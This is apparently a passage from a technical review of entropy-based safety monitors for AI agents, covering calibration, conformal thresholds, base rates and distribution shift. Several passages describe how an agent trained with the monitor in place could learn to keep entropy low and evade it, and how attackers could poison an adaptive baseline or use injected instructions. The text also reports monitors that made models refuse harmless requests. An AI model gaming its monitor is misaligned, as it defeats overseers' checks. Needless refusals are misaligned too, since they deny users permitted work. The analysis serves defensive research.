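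Slower changes damp the oscillation. *ANNEAL* (2026), an agent that compares its entropy with a moving average over about 1,000 tasks, adjusts its thresholds by only 1 per cent at a time for this reason. But a safety weight that moved slowly would react too late. If the weight starts at 0.21 and covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.79 at each step, it doesn't pass 0.417 until the fifth step. The weight could instead rise at once and fall slowly. If it fell at the same rate, the agent would remain cautious for nine steps after the danger had passed and return to its ordinary choice at the tenth.

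Such lingering is a form of *hysteresis*, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its present input. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured hysteresis in agents with a simulated mood that worsened and then recovered, using the area between the two halves of the mood's path. The area is zero if the mood recovers exactly as it declined. It was 0 for an agent without memory, 4.36 for one with a simple persistent state, and 6.85 and 21.19 for agents with moderate and high inertia.

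*Gubernaut* records several failures that show how hard it is to end a period of caution at the right time. The first version measured only the intensity of a message, so arousal rose when a user sincerely apologised. After this was fixed, arousal fell as intended, but the replies stayed defensive because the model had no indication that the conflict was over. The next version added a message saying so, but the controller sometimes sent it in the middle of an attack. The final version sends the message only if the user's latest input isn't hostile.

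Even a stable controller will sometimes make the agent needlessly cautious. If the readings in a harmless run are independent and normally distributed, about 4 per cent will exceed the $z$ of 1.71 at which the agent switches from A to B. Over 30 steps, that gives a 73 per cent chance of at least one needless switch. This does little harm if the agent moves a file instead of deleting it, but users may well turn the controller off if the agent refuses harmless requests, as SafeRemind's models did more than four times as often as before.

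### Training and attackers can suppress the signal

Training can weaken the signal even if nobody intends it to. Reinforcement learning often narrows the distributions of reasoning models, an effect called *entropy collapse*. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a remedy that rewards entropy only while entropy is below a chosen level. The reward grows slightly with each training step below that level and shrinks with each step above it. After such training, a model's average entropy partly reflects the level the developer chose. Similarly, a model trained with the low-entropy reward in *Safety Instincts* has low entropy partly because training rewarded it.

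The pressure becomes more direct if the agent trains with the controller in place. In the deletion example, the agent earns a task value of 1.0 when $z$ is below 1.71 and 0.5 when it is above. Training on task reward therefore favours anything that keeps entropy low when the agent chooses, whether or not its decisions improve. If the monitor measures only tool calls, the agent could learn to settle every choice in its written reasoning beforehand. A viability penalty on uncertainty has the same flaw, because the agent can avoid it by never opening a confusing file. Including actual harm in the training reward or leaving the controller out of training would reduce the incentive, though ordinary training might still change the signal.

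An attacker can't set an agent's entropy directly but can help keep it low with a clear instruction that fits the user's task. The controller in *Gubernaut* receives only numbers, so text can't give it orders, but the small model that produces those numbers reads the text. The developer acknowledges that an attack in a warm tone can pass as friendly. An entropy monitor has the same weakness because the attacker's text influences the number it receives.

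An attacker might also try to raise entropy, using contradictory file names and ambiguous notes to keep the weight high until the agent stopped working or its users disabled the monitor. If the baseline adapts over time, the same material could hide a later attack. Suppose the material gradually raises the baseline's mean from 0.3 to 0.8 nats and its standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6. An entropy of 1.4 nats then gives a $z$ of 1 instead of 2.75, the weight is 0.27 instead of 0.69, and the agent deletes the file. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would become outdated when the agent's legitimate work changed.

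## Calibration: what an entropy value says about risk

The weighting rule converts the ambiguous file's entropy of 1.4 nats into a safety weight of 0.69. The designer chose the curve that produced this weight, so it isn't a 69 per cent chance of harm. To judge whether a precaution is worthwhile, a controller needs an actual probability. If asking the user reduces task value by one unit and a wrong deletion reduces it by 20, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds 5 per cent.

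### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks cases. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged, although a prediction of 50 per cent would become one of 5 per cent. A prediction is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency. With $Y=1$ for failure and $c$ for the predicted probability of failure, this means

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that the monitor predicts. Calibration isn't sufficient either. As Lin and colleagues point out, a monitor that always predicts the average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another.

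To check calibration, researchers group predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate. An invented set of 1,000 agent steps might give these results:

| Average predicted risk | Steps | Failures | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% | 250 | 75 | 30% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 5 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |

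A *reliability diagram* plots the observed rates against the predictions, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above the diagonal, because the monitor underestimated those risks, and the last two lie below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of steps $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b-\text{predicted}_b\bigr|=0.030+0.025+0.005+0.010=0.07$$

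The failure rate rises from bin to bin, and the AUROC is 0.72. Replacing the four predictions with the observed rates would lower the ECE to 0 on these data and leave the AUROC at 0.72. Predicting the overall rate of 21 per cent at every step would also give an ECE of 0, but an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike the ECE, the *Brier score* differs between these two monitors. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better, and it is 0.143 for the corrected predictions and 0.166 for the constant one.

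ECE can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. The largest gap in the table is in the highest-risk bin, but it adds only 0.01 to the total because the bin is small. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE also depends on the number of bins and where they begin, which can change which method looks best.

### From nats to a probability

Entropy can exceed 1, and it doesn't reflect what the competing tokens would do, so it can't serve as a probability of failure. To turn entropy into a risk, the designer needs a record of past steps that gives the entropy of each and whether it failed. Logistic regression, known in this use as *Platt scaling*, fits an S-shaped curve to the record. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives its form as

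$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(A s+B)}$$

where $s$ is the signal and the data determine $A$ and $B$. If the fit gave $A=-2$ and $B=4$, an entropy of 0.2 nats would correspond to a risk of 2.7 per cent and an entropy of 1.4 to a risk of 23 per cent.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as entropy rises. It sorts the steps by entropy and merges neighbouring groups whose failure rates are in the wrong order. If four equally large groups have failure rates of 2, 6, 4 and 15 per cent, it merges the middle two into one group with a rate of 5 per cent. This follows the data more closely than a fixed curve, but it gives different entropies the same risk, which creates ties in the ranking. *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating the uncertainty of models whose internals are hidden, used 100 labelled answers per model for both isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Isotonic regression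 reduced the ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 and introduced ties, while Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged.

Both techniques fail if low-entropy and high-entropy steps are both risky. Suppose equal groups of steps with low, medium and high entropy fail 10, 2 and 10 per cent of the time. Isotonic regression merges the first two groups and estimates a 6 per cent risk for each, which is too low for the low-entropy steps and three times the true rate for the medium-entropy ones. A curve that can fall and then rise, or a separate curve for each type of action, would fit better, but either needs more labelled steps.

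### Which outcome to label

The fitted curve estimates the probability of whatever the labels record, and the probability of an error can be very different from that of successful manipulation or harm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools. There are 392 runs without an attack, 4,987 with an unsuccessful attack and 2,294 in which the attacker reached the goal. The average risk is therefore 95 per cent if the label is "attacked" and 30 per cent if it is "successfully manipulated".

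Even the narrower label can count an ordinary failure as manipulation. Some attacks in AgentDojo aim only to stop the agent from finishing its task, and the benchmark counts them as successful whenever the task remains unfinished, even if the agent ignored the attack and failed for another reason.

The safety weight is meant to reduce harm, but harm is hard to label because it is rare. If 1 per cent of steps are harmful, 100 labelled steps contain about one example. Automatic labelling doesn't easily solve this, because a judge that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless steps as harmful would wrongly flag about 50 steps in every 1,000 and correctly flag at most 10.

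A more practical approach is to predict error and successful manipulation separately, then multiply each probability by the damage the agent's access would allow. The designer should fit the calibration curves on steps with consequential actions, because a curve fitted on all steps would mostly reflect how often the agent makes trivial mistakes.

### How post-training changes entropy and calibration

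A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it on example conversations and human preferences, which is called *instruction tuning*, and often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Research from 2022 already suggested that large base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested more recent models before and after tuning on MMLU, a broad set of such questions:

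| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, in chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

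All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated. Most of the increase in ECE came from the training and a smaller part from the chat format. On average, the models were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user, depending on how the researchers asked. A monitor that prompts an agent to assess its own plan might therefore get a better estimate by presenting the plan as someone else's.

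*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models can also become overconfident without reinforcement learning, after training on example conversations alone. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on tokens other than the one in the example, reduced this overconfidence.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined calibration over meanings instead of tokens. They grouped sampled answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step. The researchers argue that training on ordinary text prediction corrects miscalibration only if the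 model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer, which long reasoning makes difficult. Most agents run on instruction-tuned models that reason at length, so they meet both conditions under which calibration was unreliable.

Entropy also varies with the model's training and the text it is processing. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports a median of 0.02 nats for Llama 3.1 70B after tuning when it wrote its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 when it read web text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning. A calibration curve fitted before such training would predict a lower risk afterwards, whether or not the agent had become more reliable.

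Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked this process in Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under a reward for correctness alone, a model earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct answer or divides it among several, so the paper overstates its case in arguing that the best possible model must do the former. But such a reward does nothing to discourage confidence in a wrong answer that the model never happens to correct.

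Fitting a new curve with Platt scaling can correct the probabilities if training changed only their scale, but it can't restore a lost ranking of right answers above wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the average probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose and moved closer together, and that the problem was worse when entropy collapsed further. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that common reinforcement-learning methods weaken this ranking.

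Developers can also train for calibration directly. Ma and colleagues have the model state its confidence after its reasoning, and they reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. This reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 on average over five sets of mathematics problems, while accuracy rose about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the improvement is in the stated confidence, and the reasoning tokens whose entropy a monitor would measure are still rewarded only for correctness.

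### Rare dangers and many steps

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when danger is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of steps are dangerous, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of them and fires on 5 per cent of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.05}=\frac{0.0080}{0.0575}\approx14\%$$

In 5,000 steps, the agent would take 50 dangerous ones. The alarm would catch 40 of them and also fire on about 248 safe steps. A controller that asked the user at every alarm would interrupt the work roughly once every 17 steps.

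The alarm would still be informative, because a step with an alarm has a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.2 per cent for a step without one. After an alarm, asking the user would be worthwhile whenever the possible damage is more than about seven times as bad as the interruption. An adjustable safety weight suits such a signal better than an automatic stop, because a false alarm does less harm when it only changes the weight.

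Entropy would make a much weaker alarm than this imaginary one. If scores for safe and dangerous steps were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80 per cent of dangerous steps with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.96. The best version of entropy that Li and colleagues found for search agents had a mean AUROC of 0.66. Under the same assumptions and false-alarm rate, an alarm with that AUROC would catch about 14 per cent of dangerous steps, and only 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

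Tests of detectors for agents show the same effect. A classifier that Abbasi and colleagues trained on agents' tool calls and behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be real if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks varied this figure from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test cases. Such high shares make detectors look far more precise than they would be in use.

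*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an extreme example. In its test set, 87 per cent of runs failed, and at least 97 per cent of alarms were correct. The best detector caught 63 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of successful runs. At those rates, 25 per cent of its alarms would be correct if 5 per cent of runs failed, and 6 per cent if 1 per cent failed.

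Calibrated probabilities also depend on the base rate. Suppose a designer fits a curve to a test set in which half the steps are dangerous, then uses it where 1 per cent are. If the signal is distributed as before among dangerous steps and among safe ones, a prediction of 50 per cent corresponds to a real risk of 1 per cent, and a prediction of 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. The designer can correct for this by adjusting the curve's constant term, but only with a good estimate of how common dangerous steps are in use.

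Checking fewer steps would help more. If all the dangerous steps were among the 5 per cent that involve irreversible actions, 20 per cent of those steps would be dangerous. If the alarm checked only those steps and kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, 80 per cent of its alarms would be real. The rates may differ for these steps, however, because agents tend to have low entropy when they write commands.

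### From steps to whole runs

Calibrated risk estimates for single steps don't necessarily combine into a calibrated estimate for a whole run. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the success of two steps depends on the same fair coin toss. Predicting a 50 per cent chance of success is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two predictions gives 25 per cent for the run. But the real chance is 50 per cent if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

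A designer can instead fit the curve to whole runs, but the result then depends on how they combine the step values into one number. For a standard agent in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the ECE was 0.306 using the last step's confidence, 0.286 using the average and 0.255 using the lowest. Lin and colleagues also found that confidence taken from an agent's own responses didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Combining early and late steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run, so a monitor that operates throughout a run needs separate calibration checks for each.

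### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number. The designer chooses the softmax temperature $T$ that gives the observed answers in a labelled set the highest probability. For an overconfident model, $T$ is above 1. The monitor can use this $T$ in its own calculations without changing how the agent samples its text.

Temperature scaling keeps the most likely token the same but can change how predictions rank by confidence, because its effect depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the top option has a probability of 60 per cent in two predictions, and the remaining 40 per cent goes to a single alternative in the first and is split equally among four in the second. At $T=2$, the top option falls to 55 per cent in the first and 38 per cent in the second. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of predictions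 with a median confidence of 0.999. After temperature scaling, the middle 80 per cent of them ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the reported confidence, so they can't separate predictions that share a value.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared temperature scaling with a trained predictor for calibrating agents' confidence. The predictor calculates 48 features from a run's token probabilities, including averages, variances and changes between steps, and combines a selection of them by logistic regression. The test questions ranged from short factual ones (SimpleQA) to graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

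| Questions | Measure | Token confidence at the last step | After temperature scaling | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | AUROC | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | ECE | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| | AUROC | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on all three sets but hardly changed the ranking. On HLE, the trained predictor nearly eliminated the calibration error but was only moderately better than guessing at telling successes from failures. Its Brier score there was 0.090. If an agent answered 10 per cent of questions correctly, predicting 10 per cent every time would also score 0.09. A very low ECE on hard questions may therefore mean mainly that the predictor has learned how rarely the agent succeeds.

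Temperature scaling can't add information about harm. Even if it makes the model's probability of "delete" match how often deletion follows in the training examples, that probability doesn't show whether the deletion is a mistake.

### Conformal thresholds

A *conformal threshold* limits false alarms without estimating the probability of harm. The designer records the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ harmless cases. For a new case with score $s$, the monitor calculates

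$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p\le\alpha$. With 999 harmless cases and a limit $\alpha$ of 1 per cent, the alarm sounds if no more than nine of them scored at least as high as the new case.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) state that the probability of an alarm on a harmless case is at most $\alpha$ under two conditions. The designer must fix the scoring method beforehand, and the new harmless case and the recorded ones must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This probability averages over the random choice of recorded cases, so an unlucky set can produce a higher false-alarm rate. The guarantee doesn't limit how many dangers the monitor misses or what share of its alarms are false. If 1 per cent of cases were dangerous, and a monitor flagged 1 per cent of the harmless cases and a tenth of the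 dangerous ones, 91 per cent of its alarms would be false.

Bista and colleagues tested the method on e-mails, using 2,000 legitimate messages for calibration and aiming to flag at most 1 per cent of legitimate e-mails. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the messages, an ordinary threshold flagged 4.0 per cent of legitimate e-mails and caught 93.8 per cent of spam and phishing. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8 per cent and caught 87.5 per cent. With GPT-4o, which returned only ten different scores, switching to the conformal threshold reduced the share caught from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression made no difference for either model, because the scores were too coarse for these adjustments to move the threshold.

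The method also needs at least 99 harmless cases for a limit of 1 per cent, because $p$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. A monitor for industrial maintenance agents, also called *ConfGuard* but unrelated to the backdoor defence, had only 50 engines in each calibration group, so it never raised an alarm at that limit.

For agents, exchangeability fails between steps because each step depends on the earlier ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robots, instead calibrates on the highest score in each successful run. If whole runs are exchangeable, at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs will then contain any false alarm. Limiting false alarms per run is much stricter than limiting them per step. If steps were independent, a 5 per cent limit for a run of 5,000 steps would allow false alarms on only about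 0.001 per cent of steps, and a weak signal would catch almost nothing at that threshold.

The designer can also reverse the guarantee by calibrating on dangerous cases, which limits the rate of missed dangers. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this approach to limit the chance that a robot accepts an action that causes a spill. With entropy, the resulting alarm could be useless. If a fifth of dangerous steps have almost no entropy and the limit on missed dangers is 10 per cent, the threshold has to be close to zero, and the alarm will sound at nearly every step.

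### Predicting an unsafe response from its first tokens

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the probability of an unsafe outcome directly. After a model has written the first few tokens of a response, they sample 16 possible continuations of up to 512 tokens, and a separate model judges whether each full response is unsafe. The share judged unsafe is the estimated probability, so 4 unsafe responses out of 16 give 25 per cent. ProbGuard, a second language model, learns to predict this share from the prompt and the first model's probability distributions for those first tokens, so it doesn't need to sample continuations in use.

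Its input retains much more information than entropy does. For each position, the input is a probability-weighted average of numerical representations of the 50 most likely tokens' meanings, so it distinguishes a confident "delete" from an equally confident "ask", which entropy can't.

Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets, with responses from Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. After ten tokens, its Brier scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 and were the lowest of 14 methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 and was the lowest in eight of the nine. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.025, against 0.098 for the next-best method.

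The researchers also tested whether ProbGuard could stop jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B after ten tokens, using six attack methods on 200 harmful requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time on one set of requests and 37.8 per cent on the other. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8 and 0.7 per cent. Llama-Guard3, the best alternative on average, reduced them to 3.7 and 1.2 per cent.

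The calibration comparison favours ProbGuard, because it was trained to predict these targets while most of the alternatives were trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The output distributions may also contribute less than the training method, since much of the information ProbGuard uses seems to be in the text itself. A version that received only the generated tokens had an ECE of 0.018 on Qwen3-8B and 0.006 on Gemma2-9B, slightly better than the full version's 0.025 and 0.007. Its Brier scores were slightly worse for both models, and it did clearly worse on both measures for Llama3-8B.

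The targets also depend on the judge, which wrongly marked 5.8 per cent of safe responses as unsafe in a separate test. If it erred at the same rate on the sampled continuations, a response with no real risk would get a target of about 6 per cent on average. An error of that size would matter little for harmful prompts, where the risk is often high, but it would be much larger than a real risk of 1 per cent. The jailbreak test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often ProbGuard would stop a harmless answer.

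An agent would need a different version of ProbGuard. The designer would have to run each sampled continuation with simulated tools to obtain the targets, since executing 16 versions of a real task could cause harm. The labels would have to describe what the actions did to the folder instead of whether the text was acceptable. ProbGuard would also have to give its estimate before the agent finished writing the command, and a command to delete a file can be shorter than ten tokens.

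## How distribution shift changes the signal

A calibration curve describes the steps used to fit it. In use, an agent encounters different folders, different users and longer conversations, and its operator may replace the underlying model. Any such difference between tuning and use is a *distribution shift*. Some shifts change only how often an entropy alarm sounds, while others change what it indicates.

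### New inputs, new relations and new models

The distribution of entropy values, $P(H)$, determines how often readings pass a threshold. How well a reading predicts failure depends on $\Pr(Y=1\mid H)$, the probability of failure ($Y=1$) at each entropy value.

The simplest shift is a change of inputs. Suppose the designer sets the alarm threshold at 1.4 nats while the folder-tidying agent is writing summaries for its user, with an average entropy of 0.9 nats. The agent then starts updating a customer database through tool calls with fixed fields, and its average entropy drops to 0.1 nats. Even if each entropy value carries the same risk as before, the alarm will now rarely sound, including when the agent is about to overwrite the wrong record.

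Inputs also change within a single run. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in agents that used a search engine or a Python interpreter. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and rose more after search results than after Python output. They attribute the rise to the difference between outside text and the model's own reasoning. Their training method explores more alternatives at those points, so they treat high entropy as an opportunity to learn rather than a danger.

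Thresholds often transfer poorly between tasks. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, an entropy score computed from several sampled answers missed the target by an average of 3 percentage points when the threshold came from the same question set, and by 10 points when it came from other factual questions or from mathematics problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 5 to 7 points in all three cases, so the shift did no harm. A threshold can also become too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Llama could answer 69.5 per cent of a set of science questions under a threshold tuned on similar questions,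 but only 28.8 per cent under one tuned on a different set. With the transferred threshold, Qwen and Gemma could answer none, so an agent in their position would ask its user at every step.

New inputs can also change the risk curve, even if the agent is as reliable on each kind of file as before. Suppose that at an entropy of 0.2 nats, the agent mishandles 2 per cent of ordinary files and 20 per cent of files whose names resemble junk. If a tenth of the files in the tuning data have such names, the risk at 0.2 nats is 3.8 per cent. For a customer with equal numbers of both kinds, it is 11 per cent.

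The relation between entropy and failure may also change direction. At one company, most wrong deletions might involve files with ambiguous names, for which the agent's output entropy is high. Another company might start the names of its signed contracts with "tmp", and the agent would delete them with low entropy. The overall distribution of entropy could look the same at both companies, even though failures at the second would occur at low values.

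In *AlphaDiana*, the relation between entropy and failure reversed between harnesses and also within one harness. Under OpenCode, failed runs had higher entropy than successful ones at around four tool calls, but lower entropy at six or more. Bakman and colleagues found that a prompt telling models to be confident and avoid hesitation made several uncertainty measures worse at identifying wrong answers. Typing errors and a few earlier questions in the conversation had little effect.

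Finally, the operator may change the model or its settings, and the same input will then produce a different entropy. The ambiguous file might have an entropy of 1.4 under the old model and 0.05 under a new one that almost always deletes such files. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured entropy over the possible answers to questions in economics, business and medicine. Gemma 3 27B had zero entropy about 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 20 to 30 per cent for Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B. An alarm set just above zero would flag about a tenth of Gemma's answers and at least 70 per cent of the other models'.

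A threshold chosen under one group of settings can work poorly under another, even when the model stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used conformal thresholds to produce lists of candidate answers that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. They tested eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. On one set of exam questions, with the models running at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, the lists included the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time when the threshold came from the same settings. When it came from other settings, the average fell to 63.9 per cent, and the worst result was 50.8 per cent. The effect was much smaller on a set of phone commands, the test most like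 an agent's tool calls.

Using the most cautious threshold from all the settings restored the target in nearly every case but made the lists longer. An entropy monitor set the same way would raise more false alarms. Recalibrating after each change is better when the operator knows about the change, but a provider may update a model without notice.

Some thresholds are more stable. *AdaDec* (2025) learns an entropy threshold for deciding when a code-writing model should compare alternatives before choosing a token. The best threshold was originally about 0.985. On two sets of data-science problems with different prompts, it was 0.974 and 0.918. The paper recommends relearning the threshold only after the model is trained further. All these tasks involve writing code, so the threshold may not suit an agent's messages to its user.

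### When accuracy falls and mean entropy doesn't

If entropy rose whenever tasks became harder, a monitor could at least detect that the agent had moved beyond familiar work. Gamal Eldin tested this with 18 physics tasks, six at each of three levels of novelty. The first level required textbook results, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. The second changed the laws of physics, for instance by making gravity weaken with distance at a different rate, which changes orbital speeds. The third used conditions unlikely to appear in any training data, such as a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Three Llama models answered at a temperature of 0.1, and people graded the answers. The last row of the table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on 1,000 mathematics problems per level.

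| Model | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.339 nats, 4 of 6 correct | 0.361 nats, 1 of 6 | 0.357 nats, 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360 nats, 4 of 6 | 0.354 nats, 0 of 6 | 0.332 nats, 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091 nats, 6 of 6 | 0.103 nats, 4 of 6 | 0.102 nats, 1 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 nats, 95.0% | 0.167 nats, 81.9% | 0.186 nats, 61.8% |

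GPT-4o-mini's mean entropy varied by only 0.019 nats, so the mean alone would hardly have revealed the fall in accuracy. The table also shows that the normal level of entropy depends heavily on the model. The 70B model's entropy on the tasks it mostly failed was less than a third of the 3B model's on the tasks it mostly passed.

The Llama results are weaker evidence, because six tasks per level are too few to rule out moderate differences. For the two smaller models, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.12 to 0.19 nats. Gamal Eldin counts means within 0.10 nats of each other as equivalent, and confirms equivalence only for the 70B model. But that model's mean entropy was about 0.10 nats, so it could have doubled and still nearly met this standard. The study reports p-values of at least 0.568 for all comparisons, but its means and standard deviations imply a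 p-value of about 0.10 between the 70B model's easiest and hardest levels, so the small rise may be real.

The temperature is a less serious concern. Low temperatures compress differences in entropy, but the ratio between the first two levels stayed between 0.90 and 1.15 when Gamal Eldin repeated the tasks at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

Nearly equal averages can also hide a useful difference between individual answers. If the mean entropy of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers were the same at every level, and the mean for its right answers were also constant, the rise from the easiest to the hardest level would imply that wrong answers averaged about 0.04 nats more than right ones. The dip at the middle level shows that this assumption is too simple. Whether a gap of that size is useful depends on how much individual answers vary, which the study doesn't report. Using only the ten most likely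 tokens also lowers the measured entropy most when the model spreads probability over many tokens, as it might on an unfamiliar problem.

### Descriptive and regulatory uncertainty

The study's main argument doesn't depend on these averages. Gamal Eldin calls uncertainty *descriptive* if it carries information about a system's errors, and *regulatory* if it affects the system's later state (its parameters and any persistent memory) or the physical resources its computation uses. When a model with fixed parameters generates text, entropy depends on the parameters, the temperature and the context, but it doesn't change the parameters. Each token also takes the same number of operations for a given context length, whether it is right or wrong. Token entropy could therefore predict every mistake without being regulatory. The self-regulating digit classifier that Man and colleagues built would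 qualify as regulatory, since its predictions altered its learning rate.

An outside controller can respond to entropy, but Gamal Eldin considers this external regulation, in which the model's errors do not change the model. That is correct if "the system" means the model, but if it means the whole agent, including its context, memory and tools, a controller that inserts a warning or withholds a permission does change the system's state. Gamal Eldin accepts that this depends on what counts as the system's policy, and leaves open whether self-correction within a context is a limited form of regulation.

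Where the regulation happens hardly matters for preventing harm. A thermostat controls a room's temperature even though it is separate from the boiler. But a controller will regulate the agent badly if its signal is no longer informative after a distribution shift. Making errors physically harmful to the model wouldn't solve this problem, because the model would still need to detect an error before it could respond. In the "tmp" example, nothing in its context indicates an error.

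### A model reading its own text

Entropy can drift during a run even if the task stays the same. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, five chat models read their own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, did not show this lower entropy on the chat version's answers.

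Part of the explanation is that unsurprising text makes a model more certain about what comes next. If $S$ is the surprisal of the latest token and $H$ was the entropy before it, the relative change in entropy is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

where $a$ is positive. At a temperature of 1, surprisal equals entropy on average, so the first term has no overall effect. A lower temperature selects likelier tokens. In the toy choice between "move", "delete" and "ask", the average surprisal at a temperature of 0.7 is 0.88 nats, measured against the original distribution's entropy of 0.96. The first term then pulls entropy down, token after token. In tests with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a higher one. For the chat version, $\beta$ was also strongly negative at the start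 of an answer, so entropy fell even after a token of average surprisal.

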